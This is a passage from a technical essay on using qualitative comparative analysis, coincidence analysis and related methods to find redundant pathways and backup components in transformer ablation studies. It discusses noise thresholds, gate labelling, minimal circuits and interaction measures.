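In the second formula, A and B are a common cause of M and Y, and M is a by-product that has no effect on the behaviour. M and A\*B always occur together, so we can't distinguish them using any row of this table. Baumgartner and Ambühl show the same ambiguity in a noise-free data set that contains every configuration compatible with either formula.

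The number of possibilities grows with each extra measurement. Mierau, Harbecke and Schmidt, in *Uncovering Constitutive-Mechanistic Models in the Cognitive and Biological Sciences*, give a small example in which D\*E causes H, F\*G causes I, and both branches lead to J. Four formulas for J fit equally well:

D\*E\*F\*G ↔ J

D\*E\*I ↔ J

F\*G\*H ↔ J

H\*I ↔ J

Each of the two branches might reach J directly or through its intermediate step, which gives two times two possibilities.

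The order of a transformer's layers rules out some wirings. Suppose that three later components, M₁, M₂ and M₃, are all active exactly when A and B are intact, and that they and Y each get their signal from a single source. If the components' order is unknown and cycles are impossible, 64 wirings fit. If the components are in successive layers, M₁ can get its signal only from A\*B, M₂ can get it from A\*B or M₁, M₃ has three possible sources, and Y has four. That leaves 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 wirings.

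An analyst who gives CNA this order can also specify that factors on the same level don't affect one another, which is true of attention heads in the same layer. Cycles are also impossible, because information only moves forward while a transformer computes its next word. In one of Baumgartner and Ambühl's data sets, excluding cycles reduced the number of formulas from 72 to 23.

We can't tell from layer order whether A and B affect the output through M or directly, because later layers can read A and B from the residual stream whether or not M uses them. If each layer could read only the one before it, some of these direct routes would be impossible.

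The experimenter can settle the question by overriding M, which creates the combinations missing from the table. The experimenter first ablates C to disable the other pathway, then holds M inactive with A and B intact in one run, and holds M active with A ablated in another.

| Role of M | Y with A and B intact, M held inactive | Y with A ablated, M held active |
|---|---|---|
| M carries the signal | no | yes |
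| M is a by-product | yes | no |
| either route is enough | yes | yes |
| both routes are necessary | no | no |

Neither formula describes the mechanisms in the last two rows. If either route is enough, the pathway A\*B contains redundancy that ablating whole components would not have revealed, because A and B control both routes.

### Components made of other components

Mierau and colleagues were mainly interested in a different relationship, the one between a mechanism and its parts. Philosophers call this constitution and usually distinguish it from causation, because the parts don't come before the whole and then produce it. In a brain, for example, a network of neurons makes up a larger system, which affects other systems on its own level.

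QCA and CNA were both run on a table built from a mechanism with ten factors on two levels, D to J below and A to C above, with the order of the levels specified. QCA returned 32 formulas for individual factors, and CNA returned 160 combined ones. None was an acceptable model of the mechanism. A complete model should include both what causes C on its own level, such as A\*B, and what makes it up on the level below, such as J. CNA allows only one formula per outcome in each solution, so each solution could include only one of these for C.

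Giving the software an ordering of the levels doesn't fix this. If the analyst allows causes only from the lower level, the output omits all causal relations within a level. If the analyst also allows causes from the same level, the software produces formulas that mix levels, such as A\*F\*G ↔ C, which has no clear meaning as either causation or constitution.

Mierau and colleagues therefore wrote a program called mLCA (multi-Level Coincidence Analysis), which requires the analyst to assign each factor to a level. It keeps a formula only if all the factors on its left side share a level and the outcome is on that level or one level higher. It classifies the formula as causal if the outcome is on the same level, and as constitution if it is one level higher. It then assembles causal models for each level, with at most one formula per outcome and no cycles, and uses the constitution formulas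 to link the levels.

To test mLCA, Mierau and colleagues generated 10,000 random noise-free tables with six factors on a single level, and ran mLCA on all but the slowest, 9,539 in total. After they filtered CNA's output to meet mLCA's stricter conditions, the two programs agreed every time. This shows that mLCA handles ordinary causal structures correctly, but the test used CNA's formulas as input and covered only one level. To test mLCA on multiple levels, they used several mechanisms of their own and checked that the right model was among the results.

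The right model was usually one of many. In the ten-factor example, mLCA still allows all four formulas for J, and the number of models grows with each added factor and level. Mierau and colleagues conclude that choosing among them depends partly on the researcher's abilities and aims. They point out that more causal knowledge would shorten the list, but that the program is supposed to provide that knowledge.

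An ablation table mixes levels if it has one column for an MLP block and others for neurons inside it. Suppose the behaviour Y needs head A and block B, only neurons N and O matter in B, and the table counts B as intact when both neurons are. Then A\*B ↔ Y and A\*N\*O ↔ Y fit equally well, because they describe the same mechanism at two levels of detail. A reader could mistake them for rival explanations, which putting blocks and neurons in separate tables avoids.

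Researchers who can intervene on a network have less reason for pessimism than Mierau and colleagues suggest, because overriding M gives them causal information that a table of observations lacks. Overriding can't separate a block from its neurons, since ablating all the neurons also disables the block, but the network's architecture already specifies which neurons belong to which block.

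## Noise and the thresholds for a good fit

So far, every row of the table has been correct. In a real experiment, some rows may be wrong, and the same ablation may give different results on different prompts. QCA and CNA handle this with thresholds that allow some exceptions, but in a small table, a threshold low enough to allow one error may also allow false pathways.

### Where noise comes from

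Baumgartner and Ambühl define noise as the share of cases incompatible with the structure that produced the data. Their theory treats causation as deterministic, so they attribute noise to measurement error and uncontrolled causes. The assumption of determinism suits a neural network better than a hospital. If the weights, prompt and replacement activations are fixed, and the experimenter reads the answer directly from the logits, repeating an ablation should give the same answer.

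Most of the noise in an ablation table will probably come from using many prompts. If ablating A and C stops the behaviour Y on 18 of 20 prompts, the other two are exceptions to any formula that contains only components. Drawing a new replacement activation for each run also adds noise. In IOI, for example, the replacement might come from a prompt with the same correct name. The table would then record the component as ablated even though it still supplies the right answer.

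Components left out of the table add noise only when the prompt or the baseline varies. Rounding differences matter much less. They arise because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from run to run, but they can change a row only if the output is almost exactly at the cut-off between yes and no.

Some rows are consistently wrong, which is different from noise in this sense. If an ablation pushes the network into an abnormal state that breaks a working pathway, it may do so on every prompt, and the row will look perfectly reliable.

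### One wrong row

Suppose an experimenter runs each configuration of the four-component example once and wrongly records a failure in the row with only A and B intact. The table still shows Y when A and B are intact along with C, D or both. With all thresholds at 1, QCA and CNA return

A\*B\*C + A\*B\*D + C\*D ↔ Y

This formula fits the faulty table perfectly, but it wrongly implies that ablating C and D together stops Y. It also puts C and D on pathways with A and B.

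An analyst who suspects an error might lower CNA's consistency threshold. A\*B now has a consistency of 0.75, because Y is present in three of its four rows. A threshold of 0.75 admits A\*B again, but no threshold can do so without also admitting A\*C, A\*D, B\*C and B\*D, which have a consistency of 0.75 even in the correct table.

If the coverage threshold stays at 1, CNA returns five formulas. The correct one, A\*B + C\*D, has a consistency of 0.86, while the other four, such as A\*C + B\*D + C\*D, have a consistency of 0.75. The correct formula is also the shortest, so an analyst who chose by fit and length would pick it. But with both thresholds at 0.8, CNA returns only A\*B\*C + C\*D and A\*B\*D + C\*D, which are both wrong. Lowering the threshold doesn't help QCA, because the row labels stay the same.

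The opposite error adds a false pathway. If the experimenter wrongly records a success in the row where only A and C are intact, strict fitting returns A\*B + A\*C + C\*D ↔ Y. Nothing in the table suggests that A\*C is less real than the other two pairs.

When the behaviour is monotone, an error can show up as a violation of monotonicity. Ten of the sixteen possible single errors in this table do, and the other six, which are in the rows with exactly two components intact, do not. Those six rows were enough to reconstruct the whole table when it had no errors, so errors are hardest to notice in the most informative runs. An experimenter who can't repeat every run should repeat those six first.

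### Repeating each row

Repeating an identical run usually gives the same result, so the experimenter has to vary the prompt, the replacement activations or both. Suppose each run has a 10 per cent chance of giving the wrong result, independently of the others, and the experimenter labels each row by a majority vote of its runs.

| Runs per row | Chance that a given row is wrong | Chance that all sixteen rows are right |
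|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 87% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 99% |

Nine runs per row come to 144 runs, which is cheap for four components. For 12 components, the same plan takes 36,864 runs.

QCA's usual cut-off of 0.85 does much worse here than a cut-off of one half, which would almost never mislabel a row. At 0.85, a row with 20 prompts needs at least 17 successes to count as positive. A row that should be positive falls short 13 per cent of the time, so all seven positive rows get the right label only 37 per cent of the time. The usual cut-off guards against calling a combination sufficient too easily, but in this example it causes the analysis to miss pathways because of ordinary errors. Damonte's suggestion to look for a gap in the rows' consistencies would work better, since the positive rows would cluster around 0.9 and the negative ones around 0.1.

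Majority voting is safe only if the exceptions are scattered at random. If the same prompts are exceptions in many rows, the model may be using a different pathway for them, and a majority vote would remove the evidence of it. The analyst should check for this before labelling any rows.

### When most runs keep the behaviour

Suppose Y is present in 180 of 200 runs, and an irrelevant component E is intact in half of them. Y then occurs in about 90 of the 100 runs with E intact, so E has a consistency of about 0.9. This matches the *prevalence* of Y, the share of all runs in which it occurs.

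De Souter and Baumgartner (2025), in *New sufficiency and necessity measures for model building with Coincidence Analysis*, propose correcting for this with prevalence-adjusted consistency. For a condition X, it is

(runs with X and Y) / (runs with X and Y + w × runs with X but not Y)

where w is the number of runs with Y divided by the number without it. Here w is 180/20, or 9, so E scores 90 / (90 + 9 × 10) = 0.5. An irrelevant component always scores 0.5, whatever the prevalence, because successes and failures occur in the same ratio with it as in the whole data set. Multiplying the failures by w therefore makes them equal to the successes.

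Ablation studies are especially likely to have this problem. If an experimenter ablates each component of the four-component example with 5 per cent probability, Y occurs in 99 per cent of runs. An irrelevant fifth component, E, would have a consistency of 0.99 and a coverage of 0.95. With both thresholds at 0.9, CNA would accept E ↔ Y as a formula. It would never reach A\*B, because A and B would each pass as sufficient alone. After the adjustment, E scores 0.5, A scores 0.66 and A\*B scores 1.

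Coverage has a similar weakness when a component is intact in nearly every run. As De Souter (2024) argued in *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods*, the usual measures also ignore runs in which both the condition and the outcome are absent. The necessity measure that worked best in De Souter and Baumgartner's tests uses these runs. It is called prevalence-adjusted contrapositive coverage, and is equal to

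(runs with neither X nor Y) / (runs with neither + v × runs with Y but not X)

where v is the number of runs without Y divided by the number with it. An irrelevant component again scores 0.5.

With this adjusted measure, CNA is more likely to miss a redundant pathway when the analyst lowers the threshold. In the complete, error-free table of the four-component example, A\*B alone has an ordinary coverage of 0.57 but an adjusted coverage of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.65, which De Souter and Baumgartner included in their tests, CNA would accept A\*B ↔ Y and never add C\*D.

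An experimenter can often avoid the problem by choosing a better ablation rate. According to Baumgartner and Ambühl, all the measures perform about equally well when prevalence is between 30 and 70 per cent. The ablation rates that gave the most informative runs also put prevalence in this range. In the four-component example, ablating each component half the time gives a prevalence of 44 per cent. With two pathways of four components each, the best rate of 19 per cent gives a prevalence of 68 per cent.

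### Tests of QCA on faulty data

Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, tested how much a few errors could change QCA's results on a published data set of 16 countries. QCA's formula for a strong welfare state had the same form as S\*A + S\*B, with strong unions and a corporatist industrial system together as S, a strong left party as A, and a socially homogeneous population as B. Hug, a political scientist critical of how researchers used QCA, changed the recorded outcome of one country at a time and reran the analysis.

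The formula stayed the same in 12 of the 16 runs. Changing Japan or New Zealand added a false pathway, and changing Ireland or Belgium removed a real one. Each of these four countries was the only one with its configuration, while each of the other 12 shared its configuration with at least two others. The formula therefore changed only when the altered case was alone in its row, as every case is in an ablation table with one run per row.

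Hug then changed two countries at a time, in all 120 possible pairs. According to the article's text, slightly under 40 per cent of the results stayed the same, but its table lists the original formula in only 21 runs, or 17.5 per cent. The most common result in the table, at 37.5 per cent, is a different formula. On either figure, two errors among 16 cases usually changed the result. Hug considered such error rates realistic, citing estimates that studies of civil war and social protest misclassify up to 20 per cent of outcomes.

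Another way to test a method is to give it data with no pattern. The sociologist Stanley Lieberson suggested randomly reassigning the values in a data set and checking whether QCA still found a pattern. QCA's defenders replied that its thresholds for consistency and for the minimum number of cases per row would filter out random patterns. Gibson and Vann (2018), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, tested this claim on a very large number of random data sets of 10 to 60 cases, counting any formula QCA returned as a false result.

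Both thresholds helped, but the minimum number of cases was more useful. Raising that minimum by one case roughly halved the odds of a false result. Raising the consistency threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut the probability of a false result from about 0.5 to 0.2 when the outcome occurred in 10 per cent of cases, but made false results slightly more likely when it occurred in 90 per cent. The conservative solution gave fewer false results than the parsimonious one, particularly in tables with many factors.

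Gibson and Vann also offer a program for checking individual studies. It creates 2,000 random data sets with the same number of cases and factors as the real one, and with each factor as common as it is in the real data, then reports how often QCA returns a formula. Their example is a study of Tea Party rallies in 67 Florida counties. With a consistency threshold of 0.85 and a minimum of one case per row, QCA found three combinations of conditions, all with a consistency of 1. But it also returned a formula for 94 per cent of the random data sets. When Gibson and Vann required at least three cases per row and a consistency of 0.9, one combination remained, and QCA returned a formula for only 6 per cent of the random data sets.

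These results are a good reason to run each ablation on several prompts, but they don't measure how often QCA recovers a real structure. Counting any formula as a failure is also a harsh standard. A row with only one case always has a consistency of 0 or 1, so random data with many such rows will nearly always produce a formula.

Gibson and Vann prefer to randomise each variable separately, unlike Bear Braumoeller's permutation test, which keeps the conditions as observed and randomises only the outcome. Braumoeller's approach seems more suitable for ablation data, because the experimenter chose the ablations and only the outcomes are in question.

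In a complete table, the length of the formula is a better test of whether a pattern is real than the existence of a formula. The seven successes in the four-component example could be distributed over its sixteen rows in 11,440 ways, and QCA would return a formula for every one. Only 48 of these, or 0.4 per cent, have a formula as short as A\*B + C\*D, and only three of those have one that contains no ablated components. Chance alone is therefore very unlikely to produce a result like this, even with one run per row. An otherwise real pattern could still contain one or two errors, which was Hug's concern.

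### CNA's benchmarks and robustness scoring

CNA's results can depend heavily on the thresholds. For one real data set in Baumgartner and Ambühl's guide, CNA returns no formulas with both thresholds at 0.9 and 20 formulas with both at 0.75. They advise against drawing conclusions from data that yield no formula even at 0.7.

Baumgartner and Ambühl describe a procedure by Parkkinen and Baumgartner that doesn't rely on a single pair of thresholds. It reruns CNA at many combinations of thresholds between 0.7 and 1 and collects all the formulas. It then scores each formula's robustness based on how many of the others are its submodels or supermodels. (A supermodel makes all the causal claims of its submodel and possibly more.) The highest-scoring formulas are those whose causal claims overlap most with the rest.

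De Souter and Baumgartner used this scoring in every run of their benchmark, with four thresholds from 0.65 to 0.95. They generated 1,000 random structures with one outcome and up to five pathways of at most three factors each. From each structure they produced nine data sets, with prevalence from 0.1 to 0.9. They removed 20 to 50 per cent of the configurations and reversed the outcome in 1 to 30 per cent of the cases. They then used CNA to analyse all 9,000 data sets with the usual measures and with four pairs of adjusted ones.

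With the usual measures, CNA performed poorly at very low and high prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1, it returned nothing for 71 per cent of the data sets, and only 54 per cent of the results it did return contained a correct formula. At a prevalence of 0.8 or more, fewer than 75 per cent of the results were correct. With the two prevalence-adjusted measures described above, at least 89 per cent were correct at every prevalence, and CNA returned nothing for at most 11 per cent of the data sets. An overall score that combined correctness, completeness and the share of non-empty results rose from 0.46 to 0.57. One of the other adjusted pairs scored 0.41, which is lower than the score for the usual measures.

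These are good results for data with so many errors and gaps, but "correct" again means only that at least one of the returned formulas was a submodel of the true one, and CNA often returned several. The best pair of measures recovered on average only 63 to 65 per cent of the true structure, counted in factor values, so the missing part could include entire pathways.

*Quantifying the quality of configurational causal models* (Baumgartner and Falk, 2024) notes that benchmark studies usually score a formula as either correct or incorrect. In the four-component example, A\*B ↔ Y counts as correct, although it misses a pathway and wrongly predicts three of the sixteen rows. A\*B\*C + A\*B\*D + C\*D ↔ Y wrongly predicts only one row but counts as incorrect.

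De Souter and Baumgartner varied prevalence by duplicating some cases and removing others. In an ablation study, prevalence can also be low because long pathways rarely stay whole. Suppose a behaviour needs four components, the experimenter ablates each of them half of the time, and 5 per cent of 1,600 runs give the wrong result. The pathway is whole in 100 runs, and 95 of these show the behaviour, but so do 75 of the other 1,500 runs, by error. The correct formula then has a coverage of 95/170, or 0.56, and an adjusted coverage of 0.69. With a threshold of 0.75, CNA would reject it on either measure. De Souter and Baumgartner expect their results to hold when the structure itself makes the outcome rare, but they did not test this.

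De Souter and Baumgartner are also developers of CNA. They applied robustness scoring to every set of measures, so we can't tell from their benchmark how much the scoring contributed.

Robustness scoring can also select the wrong formula. For the faulty table with one wrong row, CNA would return 14 different formulas across thresholds from 0.7 to 1. The strict but wrong formula, A\*B\*C + A\*B\*D + C\*D, is a supermodel of all 13 others, so it gets the highest possible score. The correct formula, A\*B + C\*D, is related to only three of the others. The score rises with agreement between analyses of the same data, and here every analysis includes the same error.

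The two formulas differ only on the row where just A and B are intact. An experimenter could choose between them by repeating that ablation on a few more prompts, without adjusting any thresholds.

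## Other ways to find alternative pathways

Methods other than QCA and CNA could also find alternative pathways. Interpretability researchers have ways to sort a network's connections into logic gates, to prove that a circuit is minimal, and to measure how the effects of ablations combine. Statisticians have a form of regression that searches for Boolean combinations. Several of these methods can handle more components than a truth table can, but most don't list every pathway.

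### Sorting edges into gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues divide circuits into "and", "or" and ADDER gates, and classify each edge by comparing the effects of noising and denoising it. Noising one input of an "or" gate doesn't change its output, because the other input still works. Denoising one input of an "and" gate doesn't change its output either, because the other input is still corrupted. Either intervention changes an ADDER's output, because each input contributes separately to the total.

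Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore search for a circuit twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They label an edge AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both.

The number of edges in an "or" gate that noising misses depends on the search method. ACDC deletes the first edge it tests and must then keep the second, so it misses one. Edge attribution patching (EAP) misses both because it uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect with all the others intact.

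To test for completeness, Chen, Yang and colleagues removed each circuit from GPT-2 small and measured the rest of the model's accuracy on IOI. Lower accuracy indicated a more complete circuit. These are the results for circuits of 1,000 edges.

| Search method | Noising only | Denoising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| EAP | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning | 32% | 27% | 26% |

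Most of the improvement comes from denoising. Denoising alone isn't a good substitute, though, because its circuits do the task less well by themselves.

The combined search also gave more stable circuits. Chen, Yang and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges that differed between pairs of circuits. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, adding denoising reduced the average difference by about 90 edges with Edge Pruning, 22 with ACDC and 5 with EAP. They report only these reductions, so it is unclear how much variation remained. The combined search takes at most twice as long as the original one.

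A weakness of the method is that it assumes the two circuits should have equal numbers of edges. The noising circuit is supposed to contain the "and" and ADDER edges, and the denoising circuit the "or" and ADDER edges. Making the circuits the same size therefore forces the number of "and" edges to equal the number of "or" edges, even if the network has more of one than the other. Suppose the network has 40 "and" edges, 10 "or" edges and 60 ADDER edges. Noising finds 100 edges, and denoising should stop at 70. If denoising continues to 100, it adds 30 edges that don't belong, and the method will count any of these that noising didn't find as "or" edges.

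Chen, Yang and colleagues defend the assumption with a score for how well the labels match the effects of removing one or two edges. The best ratio of noising to denoising edges was between 1.03 and 1.12 for all three search methods and all three tasks, but they ran these tests only on GPT-2 small. The labels seem to carry some information, since on IOI "or" gates mostly joined heads that do the same job, as backups would, while "and" gates joined heads with different jobs.

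### Gates inside gates

An alternative pathway can contain several gates, one feeding another. Suppose that in the four-component example, A and B feed a component M that needs both, C and D feed a component N that needs both, and the output needs either M or N. The network then has four "and" edges and two "or" edges.

If the search tests each edge separately, noising finds nothing. Denoising finds the two edges into the output, because M's saved activation already contains what A and B contributed. The method therefore identifies the "or" gate correctly but misses A, B, C and D.

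ACDC finds more edges but mislabels them. It starts at the output and works backwards. When noising, it deletes M's edge because N still works, and then keeps N's whole pathway. When denoising, it keeps both edges into the output. It then restores A's edge. This doesn't change Y, so ACDC leaves the edge restored. Because A's edge is already restored, restoring B's edge brings back Y. The same happens with C and D.

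| Edge | True gate | In the noising circuit? | In the denoising circuit? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M to output | or | no | yes | or |
| N to output | or | yes | yes | ADDER |
| A to M | and | no | no | none |
| B to M | and | no | yes | or |
| C to N | and | yes | no | and |
| D to N | and | yes | yes | ADDER |

Only two of the six labels are right. A different search order changes which two are right, but not how many. But the two circuits together contain five of the six edges, compared with three for noising alone, so the method could help in choosing factors for a table.

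In the first version of the paper, Chen, Yang and colleagues assume for their analysis that every gate connects directly to the output, because gates in between make it hard to isolate each gate's effect. In the final version, they acknowledge that a greedy search may miss "or" gates beneath branches of "and" gates, and that the method can't identify XOR gates.

### Circuits that come with a proof

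Hadad and colleagues instead ask how small a circuit can be, and they distinguish four grades of minimality. They describe a six-component XOR network that has an example of each grade. In this network, A outputs the correct answer and some of the other components cancel out.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing some component breaks the circuit | A, B, C, D, E |
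| locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | A, B, C |
| subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | B, D |
| cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer components | A |

Alternative pathways are circuits of the third grade, since a subset-minimal circuit is the same thing as a minimal sufficient set.

With n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in roughly log n tests, while finding a locally minimal one can take about n² tests. If the behaviour is monotone, a single greedy pass of n tests finds a subset-minimal circuit. The pass removes each component in turn and puts it back only if the circuit fails without it. Any component put back remains necessary, because later removals only shrink the circuit, and a smaller circuit would also fail without that component if the behaviour is monotone.

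In the four-component example, a pass that tries A first returns C\*D, and a pass that tries C first returns A\*B. Neither pass shows that the other pathway exists. Repeating the pass in random orders would find both, but it favours short pathways. For A\*B + C\*D\*E\*F, two thirds of the orders start with a component of the longer pathway, and all of these return A\*B.

Hadad and colleagues use the hitting-set relation between circuits and blocking sets to find a single smallest circuit. Their algorithm ablates all single components, then all pairs, and so on, and records which sets block the behaviour. After each round, it calculates the smallest set that includes at least one component from every recorded blocking set. If this set works as a circuit, no smaller circuit exists. In the four-component example, the second round finds all four blocking sets. The smallest sets that include a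 component from all four are A with B, and C with D. The algorithm returns one of these and stops, although the recorded blocking sets are enough to list both pathways.

In their experiments, Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components. If a behaviour has four separate pathways, every blocking set has at least four members, so this search would find none.

In small image networks, Hadad and colleagues also compared circuits checked only on sampled inputs with circuits that a verification program had proved to work over a whole range of inputs.

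| Data set | Average size, sampled | Average size, proven | Sampled circuits that held over the whole range | Average time, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The sampled searches took less than a third of a second on average, but more than half of the circuits they found failed somewhere in the range. The proven circuits were only slightly larger. When the researchers varied the replacement activations instead of the inputs, 33 to 63 per cent of the ordinary circuits held.

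The rows of an ablation table also depend on sampled prompts and replacement values, so some rows might change if the samples were slightly different. A yes-or-no outcome should be less sensitive to such changes than these circuits, which had to match the network's output within a set tolerance. Nobody can yet check this by proof in a large language model, because verification programs can't handle networks that large.

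### From one pathway to all of them

For a monotone behaviour without noise, greedy passes and hitting sets together can find every pathway. Gurvich and Khachiyan's method alternates between the two in a similar way. For example, suppose a model has 144 heads, of which only A, B, C and D matter, with the usual formula A\*B + C\*D ↔ Y.

1. A greedy pass over all 144 heads returns C\*D.
2. The experimenter ablates C alone. Y survives, so there must be another pathway. A greedy pass over the other 143 heads returns A\*B.
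3. The experimenter ablates A with C, A with D, B with C, and B with D, each time leaving everything else intact. Y stops in all four runs.

There can't be a third pathway. It would have to lack at least one of A and B and at least one of C and D, so it would still have worked in one of the four runs in step 3. The whole procedure takes 292 runs per prompt, while ablating every pair of heads would take 10,296. If any one of eleven heads were enough for the behaviour, the same approach would find all eleven in about 1,540 runs, without searching through sets of eleven.

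This method is a serious alternative to QCA and CNA, but it is fragile. If the run with A and B ablated wrongly shows a failure in the four-component example, the greedy pass keeps B and returns B\*C\*D, with no sign of an error. Each pass also ends with nearly the whole network ablated, when abnormal states are most likely. The number of passes grows with the number of pathways, so the 12-component sum with a cut-off of six would need 924 passes.

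### What complexity theory rules out

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard these searches are in the worst case for multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as components.

Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete even for one input, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The problem is still hard if the network is shallow or if a circuit slightly larger than the smallest is acceptable. If the circuit has to work on every possible input, the problem belongs to a complexity class that is probably even harder.

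Redundancy raises two further problems. The first is counting the sufficient circuits. This is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, even if only minimal circuits count. A method that could quickly list all the alternative pathways of any network would also solve the counting problem whenever the list was short enough to write down. The second is deciding whether a behaviour survives every ablation of up to k neurons from a chosen set. This is hard in general, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that it becomes manageable if the set is small. An analyst makes the same compromise by running a complete table for a shortlist of 12 neurons.

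Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is easy by comparison. Adolfi and colleagues suspect that ACDC often succeeds because it solves this easier problem, which would explain why its circuits contain unnecessary components and vary so much between runs.

Some networks are easy to analyse despite these results. The 144-head example is easy because its behaviour is monotone and has only two short pathways. But QCA and CNA can't avoid the worst case either, because the researcher has to run the ablations before the software can simplify the table.

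### Measuring interactions

Interaction measures work on the original numbers. IOI's name movers and their backups have a positive interaction, which means that ablating them together does more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the same effect for a group of heads in GPT-2 that help it copy repeated sequences. Ablating the whole group destroyed far more of the copying ability than the separate ablations combined.

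The word "redundancy" can also refer to the opposite pattern. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which examines a model trained on data from cells, uses it to describe earlier results in which ablating two related features together always had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, with a median of 0.74 times the sum. Features with overlapping effects can produce this pattern, but so can two steps of a single pathway. A reader therefore has to check whether the joint effect was larger or smaller than the sum before assuming that a paper has found a backup.

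Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure the interaction between one component and the rest of the network:

interaction = (all normal) − (only this component normal) − (only this component corrupted) + (all corrupted)

The drop in output from corrupting a component in a normal run (noising) equals the rise from restoring it in a corrupted run (denoising), plus an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, restoring name-mover head 9.9 raised the logit gap by 2.58, but corrupting it lowered the gap by only 0.29, so the interaction is about −2.28.

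If Y is coded as 1 or 0, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for a component that the rest of the network can replace, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for one that works only together with the rest. For A in the four-component example, it is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. A's noising and denoising effects are also zero, so all three measures are the same as they would be if A did nothing.

Revealing A requires larger sets. The standard calculation gives each set of components an interaction, the part of the joint damage that its smaller subsets don't explain. In the four-component example, the interaction is 1 for each of the four pairs that span both pathways, −1 for each set of three, and 1 for all four. These nine numbers carry the same information as A\*B + C\*D, and calculating them requires the same complete table.

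Pair interactions alone give wrong predictions. They imply that ablating A, B and C together causes a damage of 2, but the true damage is 1. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) found a practical version of this problem in a system that chooses which attention heads to skip for each image. Adding measurements of joint removals to the pairwise ones brought the output 2 to 20 per cent closer to the full model's, depending on how many heads were involved.

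*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that the change in a head's effect after the main heads are removed equals the sum of all its interactions with them, so the method doesn't have to calculate each interaction separately. But it depends on removing the right main heads. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the score for ranking the documented backups fell from 0.94 to 0.40, where chance is 0.5. In twelve tests on IOI and copying, the correlation between a head's score and the repair it actually carried out was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12.

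Two heads can have a positive interaction without being substitutes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found such an interaction between head 8.6, which helps with IOI, and head 10.7, a negative name mover. Ablating head 10.7 normally improves the logit gap by 1.25, but only by 0.62 once head 8.6 has been ablated. Ablating both heads therefore does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, because head 10.7 does less harm when head 8.6 is gone.

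Their results also show that IOI's backups don't all respond the same way to losing the main heads. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect with or without the main heads. Head 11.2, another documented backup, hurt performance in the intact model but helped once the main heads were gone.

The behaviour doesn't look monotone either. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit gap by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name once it is ablated. A greedy pass on IOI could therefore end at a set that looks minimal but isn't, depending on the cut-off for Y.

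### Logic regression

Logistic regression, the usual statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, gives each factor a weight and adds up the weights. This sum can't reproduce the four-component example unless the analyst already knows to include A\*B and C\*D as extra factors.

Logic regression searches for these combinations itself. With two of them, L₁ and L₂, the model is

output = b₀ + b₁L₁ + b₂L₂

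Logic regression searches by changing the combinations at random, for instance by swapping one factor for another or an "and" for an "or", and mostly keeps changes that improve the fit. Baumgartner and Falk (2021), in *Configurational Causal Modeling and Logic Regression*, point out that the method, like QCA and CNA, looks for causes that work only in combination and outcomes with several alternative causes. They add that researchers in each tradition know little about the other.

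An advantage of logic regression for neural networks is that it doesn't need a cut-off. If each complete pathway adds 3 to the output, the model 3 × (A\*B) + 3 × (C\*D) fits all sixteen rows exactly. QCA would need at least two analyses with different cut-offs to describe the same network, and its formulas wouldn't show how much each pathway adds.

Because the search is random, it may miss the best model. It also focuses on fit, and a model can fit well even if some of its factors are unnecessary. For example, A\*B + A\*B\*C predicts exactly the same results as A\*B. Baumgartner and Falk see promise in using the two kinds of method to check each other. Agreement would be reassuring because the methods search in different ways, but it wouldn't reveal an error in a row that both had analysed.

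### What QCA and CNA would add

QCA and CNA can't recover a pathway that the ablations never tested. In the four-component example, the greedy pass returns C\*D after running the intact network and four ablations. Given those five rows, CNA also returns C\*D ↔ Y, with a perfect fit and no alternatives, because none of them has A\*B intact without C\*D.

QCA and CNA have an advantage when the runs are varied enough to support more than one explanation. For the usual six runs, CNA returns six formulas, so the analyst can see that there isn't enough evidence to choose between them. A greedy search or a ranking of heads would return only one answer. QCA and CNA formulas can also include ablated components, so they can describe heads that work against a behaviour, which cause the greedy search to fail.

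QCA and CNA also measure how well the formula fits. *An introduction to crisp set QCA* includes this feature in its comparison of QCA with logistic regression. If C\*D has a consistency of 0.9, an analyst can look up the runs in which C and D were intact and Y was absent. The gate labels and the greedy pass do not record such exceptions.

QCA and CNA don't measure effect sizes or show connections between components beyond the factors in the table. They also don't choose the next ablation or guarantee that their results hold beyond the tested prompts. If a behaviour is monotone and its results are reliable, greedy passes and hitting sets can give the same formula with far fewer runs. QCA and CNA are therefore most worth using for behaviours that don't meet these conditions, which seem to include IOI, and for tables that somebody has already collected.

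## Testing a recovered formula and deciding what it can be used for

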